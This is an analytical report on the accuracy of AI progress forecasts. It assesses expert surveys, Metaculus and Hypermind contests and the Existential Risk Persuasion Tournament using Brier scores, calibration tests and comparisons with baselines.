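The experts judged the overall pace well. By the analyst's estimate, they expected about nine milestones to be feasible by then, and ten were. They were less accurate about which ones. Of the seven milestones they put at 50%, four were not met (three computer games and laundry), while the milestones that were met unexpectedly were mostly in language and code. Several of these resulted from large language models, so the 32 milestones provide fewer than 32 independent tests.

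### Which objections change the result

Critics disputed several of the rulings. In the Python question, the system was supposed to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples, but language models had trained on public code that included sorting programs. The analyst applied the restriction to the request, not to the training. Neither side had strong evidence on translation. One critic ruled that AI had matched an untrained bilingual person after trying ChatGPT a few times, and the analyst ruled that it had not after asking three friends.

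Reversing a ruling on a milestone forecast at 50% doesn't change the average score, because that milestone scores 0.25 either way. The long argument about whether AI had beaten the best players of the computer game StarCraft therefore made no difference. But each milestone forecast at 10% adds 0.025 to the average if its ruling changes from "no" to "yes". The analyst later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released too late to count, could write the school essay. Counting it raises the score from 0.21 to 0.24, and also accepting the critic's view on translation raises it to 0.26, which is worse than always saying 50%. If the rulings on Python and transcription were wrong instead, the score would fall to 0.16. The analyst thought that anywhere from 7 to 15 milestones might really have been achieved, so the score could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.34.

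Some of the "no" rulings may also reflect a lack of interest, because the original question was about what a laboratory could do, and the analyst could check only what laboratories had done. For example, perhaps no laboratory with enough resources had seriously tried Angry Birds.

Rounding has little effect on the experts' average score. The analyst thought it unfairly penalised them, because a forecast between 10% and 50% always counted as 10%. Drawing straight lines between the dates instead gives Python 24% and improves its score from 0.81 to 0.57. But it also raises Angry Birds from 50% to 80%, which worsens its score from 0.25 to 0.64. The average across all 32 milestones is 0.22, almost the same as with rounding.

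The score's meaning depends most on the choice of baseline. The table compares the experts with several simple baselines, calculated from the same rulings.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Experts' dates, rounded down | 0.213 |
| 30% for every milestone | 0.215 |
| Experts' dates, with straight lines between them | 0.216 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.250 |
| Experts' dates shuffled at random among the milestones, average result | 0.267 |
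| 0% for every milestone (no change) | 0.313 |
| 10%, 50% or 90%, picked at random | 0.357 |

The experts easily beat random answers and the no-change forecast. But they did no better than someone who said 30% every time without reading the questions. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 30% was the best constant to choose, and the experts deserve some credit for getting close to the right number of successes. Yet the score contains very little evidence that they could tell which milestones would come first. About one random shuffle in nine would have matched them. (The analyst tried a single shuffle, which scored 0.31 and made the experts look more discerning than they probably were.)

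One reason may be that the researchers used ten years as a stock answer for anything that looked difficult but not absurd. Their median forecast for an even chance of success was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, including tasks as different as assembling LEGO, imitating a pop star and outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres.

The analyst also tested the pace by making every date 1.5 times later, which gave a reported score of 0.26, and 1.5 times earlier, which gave 0.29. Applying the stated rounding rule to the published medians gives 0.24 and 0.25 instead, so the experts' dates still score best, but by a smaller margin. All these scores are for the group's median forecast, and a typical individual would probably have done worse. No generalists answered the same questions in 2016, so the survey can't show whether expertise helped.

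### What later surveys expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeated the survey three times. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

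| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. Those for 2024 come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Portfolio report gives the 2022 date for all tasks as 2059.

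The forecast date for all tasks hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those fourteen months. Revising a forecast after such news was sensible, but a revision that large means the 2022 respondents had given little weight to progress of this kind, even though it was only months away. The survey team, quoted by the science news site IFLScience, found that respondents now expected 21 of the 32 shorter-term milestones earlier than before.

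Changes in who answered could explain part of the movement. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, although the team considered the participants similar. Response rates have also fallen. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) put the 2023 rate at 15% and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the invitation. According to Portfolio, the rate was 10% for the 2024 survey, whose organisers thought it probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those staff are the specialists most likely to know about unreleased models, so the survey may miss that knowledge.

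The strongest evidence against the forecasters is their 2022 answers on individual milestones. A critic of the scoring pointed out that respondents still placed several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT achieved a few months later and at least one that AI had already achieved. After a quick look at the data, the analyst agreed that respondents had given future dates for many milestones already ruled as met. The dates had moved in the right direction, with the median for answering open-ended factual questions falling from ten years to about three. The rulings were open to dispute, and some respondents may have applied a stricter standard than the analyst. Even so, it looks as if many specialists did not know the state of the art outside their own area. The critic thought this suggested that the good result for 2016 had been luck.

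### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The gap in the table's last column is hard to defend logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in every survey it was at least half a century later.

Slow adoption by employers does not justify the gap, because the question was whether machines "could be built" to do the work, not whether anyone would use them. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of jobs they could not imagine a machine doing. In 2016, Grace and colleagues put the occupations question to a separate subset of respondents, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves directly, but the wording led similar people to very different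 answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi found the implied future bizarre, because machines would surpass humans at everything and then go largely unused for generations.

The forecast date for all tasks moved by 19 years over eight years that included the arrival of ChatGPT, but changing the question's wording moved it by at least 56 years. A minister who received only one of the two dates could not know how different the other was. Because the choice of question matters this much, a small shift between surveys means little. The long-range dates are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when something will happen.

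Statistical choices add to the uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that the published curves depend on how analysts fit a distribution to each response and how they combine the results. The combined curves of Grace and colleagues imply that respondents in 2016 expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, while the plain medians of those who named years put the number at 28. That period ended in mid-2026, so a new scoring could test many more of the 50% forecasts than the eight whose dates had passed in 2023, but the scorers would have to choose between these two sets of forecasts.

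## Paid forecasts of benchmark scores, 2019–2023

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey received no reward for accuracy, and most of their milestones could not be checked against a published number. Two later contests paid forecasters for accuracy and asked mostly about figures that anyone could look up, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. Open Philanthropy funded both. It commissioned the first from Metaculus in 2019, and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started the second on the forecasting platform Hypermind in 2021.

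### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

The Metaculus tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. They covered four subjects:

- the best scores on machine-learning benchmarks
- computing hardware, such as how much computation a dollar buys on the best graphics chip, or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers
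- the number of new papers in a given research area
- economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies

Prieto scored the "Metaculus prediction", an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then makes the result more extreme. He used each forecast as it stood when its question closed.

The log score here compares a forecast with an even spread of probability over all permitted answers, which scores zero. The crowd's average score in the tournament was 0.701, so it typically gave the true value 1.6 to 2 times the probability density of an even spread, depending on whether the logarithm is base 2 or natural. The average for all resolved Metaculus questions of this type was 2.17, or 4.5 to 8.8 times the density. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero, and Prieto concludes that the crowd only narrowly beat chance.

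The 70% is not as bad as it seems, because a perfect forecaster will often lose to the even spread when something unlikely happens. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread only when the sum is from 5 to 9, which happens two thirds of the time.

The comparison with 2.17 has a different weakness, because the score depends on how wide a range the question's author allows. A forecaster who spreads all their probability evenly between 40 and 60, and is right, scores ln 5 (1.6) if the question allows answers from 0 to 100, but ln 50 (3.9) if it allows answers from 0 to 1,000. Many of the tournament's questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. The low average may therefore reflect narrower ranges and earlier deadlines. Prieto suggests that questions about AI may also be harder, or may have attracted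 less careful work despite the prize money.

He found no sign that accuracy fell as the time between closing and resolution grew from under one year to about two. This is weak evidence that longer forecasts are as good as shorter ones, because his estimate of the effect has a 95% interval of ±0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, accuracy could have changed by 0.7 a year, as much as the average score itself. The number of forecasters made no visible difference either, probably because each question already had between 25 and 100.

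### Errors in opposite directions

Prieto tested for bias with the cumulative distribution of each forecast, which gives the probability that the crowd placed at or below any given value. He read off this probability at the true value. If the crowd gave an 85% chance that the best score on a benchmark would be 70 or lower, and it turned out to be exactly 70, the reading is 0.85, so progress was faster than the crowd expected. (For measures on which lower numbers are better, he reversed the scale.)

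If the crowd is well calibrated, the readings should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of the true values falling in the lowest tenth of its forecasts, another tenth in the next, and so on. Readings clustered near 1 mean the crowd underestimated progress, and readings clustered near 0 mean it overestimated progress.

Across all 69 questions, the readings were spread evenly enough to pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected shares. But with this many questions, the gap must exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss a moderate bias.

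When Prieto separated the subjects, he found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing hardware and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain. A simple example shows how such errors can disappear from the pooled result. Let u be the reading, and suppose that half the questions are about benchmarks, with readings distributed as 2u, so that high readings are common. The other half are distributed as 2(1 − u), so that low readings are common. The density for all questions together is:

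½ × 2u + ½ × 2(1 − u) = 1

The average reading is 2/3 in one half and 1/3 in the other, but the combined distribution is perfectly even. An analyst who looked only at the combined distribution would miss that the crowd was biased on every question.

Benchmarks differ from hardware and from papers by a statistically significant margin. For the economic indicators, one of Prieto's two tests shows a clear difference from benchmarks, and the other shows a small overlap. Both tests treat the questions as independent, which probably makes the results seem more certain than they are.

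The pattern may mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while public attention and economic effects follow more slowly, though Prieto himself has doubts. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics chips, so their total computing power may have little to do with AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

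Another reason may be that a benchmark record is the best result by any team in the world, so a single unexpected paper can push it far above the forecast. One paper can't change a count of papers that much. Forecasters who imagine the progress of a typical team will tend to guess too low.

The crowd's overestimates were often large. When the true value fell below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, only one in five of those values would be below the 10th percentile. Prieto didn't think the largest errors in either direction were near misses, such as when a record-breaking paper came out the day before a deadline.

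This pattern is a reason to suspect that a crowd's forecast of when a Chinese model will reach a certain score is too late. The same doesn't apply to hardware forecasts, where the crowd expected too much.

### Other scores from Metaculus

In 2021, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 64 AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Like all such studies, it was affected by unresolved questions. The person who had written many of the site's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. If the unresolved questions differ from the resolved ones, the published scores misrepresent the crowd's accuracy.

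Metaculus had also run a separate series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, answered by a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 questions that resolved, 11 had numerical answers, and the group's average log score on those was 1.766, much higher than the tournament's 0.701. The difference may not be due to better forecasters, because the questions and their permitted ranges were different, and one or two easy questions can raise an average of 11. Prieto also gives no separate scores for the safety experts and the top forecasters, so it is unclear which of them did better.

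This group may have been underconfident on the other 23 questions, which were yes-or-no. Prieto's estimate implies that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, though his interval just includes perfect calibration.

The largest sample comes from Metaculus (2023), which analysed 152 resolved AI questions in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". It scored forecasts of quantities with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores for every possible cut-off value, so lower is better.

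| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 questions about quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction (a median that favours recent forecasts) | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction (weighted and extremized) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or an even spread) | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The "near chance" claim came from a smaller sample with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replies that even perfect knowledge of the odds doesn't guarantee a low score. In its simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were all exactly right still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

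That is good evidence that the crowd knew something, but Metaculus didn't compare the crowd with a well-chosen constant forecast, the baseline that the experts in the 2016 survey only tied. Metaculus also averaged its scores over the whole time each question was open, so they include late forecasts by people who could already see much of the answer. The 152 questions cover funding, new laws and export bans as well as what AI systems can do, so a good average score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting capability alone.

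### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt asked a narrower set of questions. Hypermind's forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, became well known. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and a model must produce the answers itself. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from the annulled question about China and GPT-4.

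The MATH benchmark looked hard when it appeared in January 2021. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) reports that the best model at the time scored about 7%, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. MATH's creators observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

| Benchmark and deadline | Best score when people forecast | Forecaster | Median forecast | Range of the forecast | Result |
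|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | Hypermind | 12.7% | Over 20% extremely unlikely | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | Hypermind | 57.1% | 90% interval ended below the result | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | Hypermind | 64.1% | Included the result | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | Metaculus | 74% | One chance in four of more than 83% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | Steinhardt | 73% | 55–90% (80% interval) | 69.6% |
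| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | Hypermind | 72.5% | Ended far below the result | 86.4% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | Steinhardt | 82% | 77–89% (50% interval) | 86.4% |

The medians for 2023 date from July 2022. On MMLU, the Metaculus crowd's forecast was close to Steinhardt's and a little higher.

In the first year, the Hypermind crowd's forecasts were far off on both. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, told a workshop that MATH scores had risen much faster than predicted. Almost all of the rise came from one paper, which Google published about its model Minerva on 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If the deadline had been 28 June, the crowd's median would have been 6 percentage points too high instead of 38 too low.

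The crowd's forecasts for later years were also too low, so timing alone doesn't explain its error. In 2021, its median forecast was 21% for June 2023, when the result was 69.6%, and 52% for June 2025. By January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

The crowd came close on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision. It predicted 73.0% on recognising actions in videos, and the result was 75.3%. For images altered to fool the model, the crowd predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. So in the first year the crowd greatly underestimated language models but not AI in general. Respondents to the 2016 survey had also been surprised mostly by language and code.

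Poor incentives might explain only some of the misses, because a better-paid group also underestimated progress on MATH. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per forecaster per question, and the website limited how uncertain a forecast could be. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They could submit any distribution, and they put only about a one-in-four chance on exceeding 50.3% by 2026, a score that Minerva reached in 2022.

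Hypermind participants could sign up on the site without having won a place through earlier tournaments, so Ajeya uses the word loosely when she calls them superforecasters. The contest is better evidence about paid generalists than about superforecasters in the strict sense.

### What the researcher did differently

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting benchmark scores for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. For the MATH benchmark, he first calculated that scores would reach 85% if they kept rising at the same rate. He expected progress to slow to about 60% of that rate, as it usually had on other benchmarks after an early jump, which gave 71%. He then listed possible improvements to the Minerva model, such as training it on more mathematics or choosing better among its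 many attempted answers, and again arrived at about 71%. He raised his forecast to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%.

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. His judgment added more on MATH than on MMLU. A forecast of no change would have missed by 19 points on each. On MATH, Steinhardt missed by three points, while a straight line would have missed by 15. On MMLU, a line through GPT-3's score in July 2020 and the score of DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022 reaches 85% by June 2023, slightly closer than his 82%. The Hypermind crowd beat the straight line on MATH but did far worse than it on MMLU.

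His knowledge of the models did help him see that the crowd's 72.5% on MMLU was too low. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla, the record holder, had scored 54.9%. These make up 19 of the exam's 57 subjects, so a model that combined the strengths of both would gain:

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19 ÷ 57 = 6.7 points

That would bring the score to 74.2% without new inventions. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that the crowd's median was below this level. Hypermind accepted forecasts for about another month, but the final forecast was still much too low.

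In *AI Forecasting*, Steinhardt (2023) also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. He had foreseen a larger and better-trained model but had forgotten that it would also learn from more data. His breakdown of the gain is partly guesswork, because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4.

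The MATH result also depended on a ruling not to count a score about ten points higher in the same OpenAI paper, because the method behind it used training data that the rules excluded. If that score had counted, the Hypermind crowd would have missed by about 15 points instead of five. Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of unclear cases, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy".

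### Did specialists improve?

Steinhardt ranks the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal first among the forecasters of 2022, followed by AI specialists, superforecasters, and then the Hypermind crowd. The specialists and superforecasters took part in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, which asked about the same benchmarks but only for 2024 and 2030. Those results were not yet available, so he compared their forecasts with the trend and with a newer Metaculus forecast, and the specialists looked better.

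This reversed his impression from the year before that researchers were even more pessimistic than the Hypermind crowd. In 2021 the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had seemed surprisingly high to him, and he wasn't sure that his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most of his colleagues expected even lower scores.

He attributes the improvement mainly to effort. In the first year he judged researchers by hallway remarks, and in the second by written forecasts with probabilities and, for some, a small reward. People who volunteer a forecast may also be the ones who know most. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded the researchers' forecasts in 2021, so the only baseline for the improvement is his recollection of what his colleagues thought.

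Steinhardt doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that forecasters had learned from an earlier mistake. By July 2022 everyone interested in these benchmarks had seen the crowd miss by 38 points, and Steinhardt wrote that he should adjust upwards because he had underestimated progress before. Generalists could have learned the same lesson. The Hypermind crowd evidently learned it for MATH but not for MMLU, so seeing the earlier miss was not enough, and knowing what the newest models could do may have made the difference.

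The specialists with the most valuable knowledge may be missing from these scores. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the existential-risk tournament said he declined to answer the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Laboratory staff who keep their employer's secrets will do the same. Tournaments therefore tend to measure how well specialists forecast from public information, and a government that could consult insiders in confidence might get better answers.

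### Two benchmarks, one model

GPT-4 produced both 2023 results, so MATH and MMLU were not independent tests of a forecaster that year. Steinhardt's forecasts for both benchmarks took into account whether any laboratory would publish a new leading language model within the year, and he allowed an 18% chance that none would.

Statisticians have a rough formula for how much correlated results are worth. If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

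n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Even a modest correlation matters when there are many questions, since twenty benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.3 provide only as much information as about three independent ones. The assumption of independence in Prieto's tests is therefore a serious one.

The forecast errors on the two benchmarks were clearly not perfectly correlated. In 2023, Steinhardt was slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, and the Hypermind crowd was nearly right on one and far off on the other. The MATH record also depended on someone training GPT-4 further on mathematics, which a new language model alone did not guarantee. Steinhardt's two forecasts can fairly be counted as somewhere between one observation and two, which is too few to establish that he, or machine-learning researchers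 in general, can forecast such scores. He makes the same reservation.

Asking the same question every year would eventually produce more independent results, but Sarma and colleagues note that the best models often score close to the maximum on a leading benchmark within two years of its release. Organisers then have to switch to a new benchmark, on which forecasters may make different mistakes.

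Raising every new forecast by the amount that earlier ones fell short would be risky. The errors of 2022 and 2023 may come largely from one period of unusually fast progress in language models, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close.

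## Specialists against superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had specialists and superforecasters answer the same questions under the same rules, which neither of the paid contests on benchmark scores did. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It mainly covered the chance that AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change would kill a large part of humanity, but it also included questions whose answers anyone could check within two or three years, such as benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen.

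By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields, but the experts were clearly more accurate on AI.

### Teams and prizes

The superforecasters came from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the process, participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. Participants could revise their own forecasts after the debates and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The teams debated 59 questions. The count of 172 is probably higher because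 many questions asked for forecasts for several different years.

Questions about 2100 resolve too late for an organiser to pay participants for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Suppose a participant puts the risk of some disaster at 5%, but guesses that the typical expert will say 4% and the typical superforecaster 1%. If the typical answers are 3% and 1%, the participant scores well, whatever the true risk is. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

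*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters skill with probabilities, and that the two groups would converge.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives figures for one question in the tournament (XPT), the date of the first "advanced AI" able to pass a demanding set of tests. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38%, while the spread of the experts' answers grew by 35%. Because the superforecasters' answers converged, there was less to gain from averaging them.

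Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the debate was spread over too many questions. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged him to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

### Who counted as an expert

The institute grouped experts by field, such as AI or nuclear weapons, with a separate group for people who study existential risk in general. An expert counted as a domain expert only on questions in their own field. A nuclear specialist's forecast about AI was therefore included in the figures for all experts but not those for AI experts.

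This left few AI experts on some questions. About 30 gave a probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI. Five gave a probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) existed. The median of five forecasts is the middle one, so one expert's absence could change it a lot.

Some of these experts may have known little about how language models work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 blog post, quotes McCluskey as saying he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". He believed the organisers had chosen experts for having a respectable publication on one of the risks, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed some machine-learning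 researchers. Still, "AI expert" in these results doesn't necessarily mean someone who trains models, and some superforecasters knew the subject well.

### The AI results

Participants made their last forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the probability each group gave to what later happened. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests understanding of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school students.

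| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

For the three benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, the thresholds were set by the results rather than chosen in advance, and well-calibrated forecasts would average 50%, as in Prieto's test of the Metaculus crowd. The experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%, so both groups underestimated progress.

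Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' error than for the specialists'. If a group is well calibrated and the three results are independent, all three percentages will be 43.5% or lower, as the specialists' were, about 8% of the time. They will be 20.1% or lower, as the superforecasters' were, less than 1% of the time. The benchmarks aren't fully independent, so bad luck is somewhat more plausible for both groups than these figures suggest.

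### What the experts' lead on the Olympiad was worth

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. The forecasts can be scored as answers to the question "Will an AI win gold by 2025?":

| Forecast | Brier score if yes (what happened) | Brier score if no | Log score if yes (what happened) | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
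| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Both groups did far worse than someone who always says 50%. The experts' lead under the Brier rule is 0.955 − 0.835, or about 0.12. Spread over 38 questions, that improves their average by only 0.003. The log score treats the superforecasters more harshly, because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

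difference in log score = ln(8.6 ÷ 2.3) = 1.32

The same ratio shows how far this one result should change a minister's mind. If she had thought the two groups' figures equally credible, she should now consider the experts' figure 3.7 times as credible as the superforecasters', which raises her confidence in it from 50% to about 79%. That is a reasonable amount to learn from one question, but it leaves a lot of doubt.

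If no AI had won gold, the experts' 8.6% forecast would have scored about 0.007 worse than the superforecasters' 2.3% under the Brier rule. At that rate, 17 similar questions that ended in "no" would cancel the experts' gain from one "yes". Under the log rule it would take about 20. Over many such questions, the experts' forecast would score better if more than about one event in twenty happened. One question can't establish how well either group judges such unlikely events.

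The choice of 2025 also favours the experts. Participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, and the question above uses 2025 because that is when it happened. If the same forecasts are scored as answers to "gold by 2023?" or "gold by 2024?", the lower probability scores slightly better each time.

The result also depended partly on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the same models would probably have missed gold, and the superforecasters would have scored better than the specialists.

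### Why the two groups tied overall

The institute compared accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and a random member of the more accurate group would beat a random member of the less accurate one about 55% of the time.

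AI makes up a small part of this comparison. The other questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and many were about unlikely events that did not happen. Nearly everyone scores well on those. If a superforecaster gave such an event a 1% chance and an expert gave it 3%, their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0009, which are almost the same. The experts' lead on AI therefore had little effect on the average, and they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology.

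Well-educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Talent and knowledge probably explain only part of this gap, since the participants also had months of discussion and the chance to win prizes.

Despite that effort, individual participants failed to beat a no-change forecast or a simple trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. A government shouldn't conclude that "no change" is a good forecast for AI. No AI had won Olympiad gold by 2022, so a no-change forecast would have given a 0% chance to the gold that AI later won.

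Combining forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy more than five times as much as choosing the best group of forecasters over the worst. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Weak evidence suggests that the median forecasts beat assuming no change, but they did not beat extrapolating the trend.

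### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On two climate technologies, both groups expected too much progress by 2024, and the experts expected the most.

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

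The experts' hydrogen forecast was $4 too low and the superforecasters' was $3 too low. For carbon capture, the experts forecast 60 times the real amount and the superforecasters 32 times. The carbon capture errors are tiny compared with world emissions, but they are very bad for forecasts of how fast a young industry would grow.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. They were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. One explanation is that specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on. They hear about its promising projects, and people who expected little from a field would mostly have chosen another one. If that is the whole explanation, the AI experts would not have been more accurate than the superforecasters if AI had progressed slowly.

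The two cases differ somewhat because the AI experts still expected too little progress. Optimism alone would more likely have made them overshoot, as the climate forecasts did. But the AI and climate experts were different people, and two climate quantities are too few to estimate a general bias among specialists.

### Did the AI experts know more?

If the AI experts did better because they understood AI better, the minister should ask them about the next benchmark too. But the table has only four results, which is little evidence for that explanation. All four concern how well AI systems read or reason, and related advances in language models produced them. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, four results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.6 independent ones.

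Steinhardt's ranking of specialists above superforecasters, which Sarma and colleagues also cite, rests on forecasts from this same tournament. The later results confirm his early impression, but they come from the same specialists and superforecasters, so treating the two as separate findings would count the same evidence twice.

Self-selection may explain part of the specialists' lead. People who study the dangers of AI and volunteer for months of debate about human extinction are likely to think AI will become powerful soon, so such a group will look perceptive whenever progress is fast. Machine-learning researchers who thought the recent advances were overrated had less reason to join. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public, is more likely to include these skeptics.

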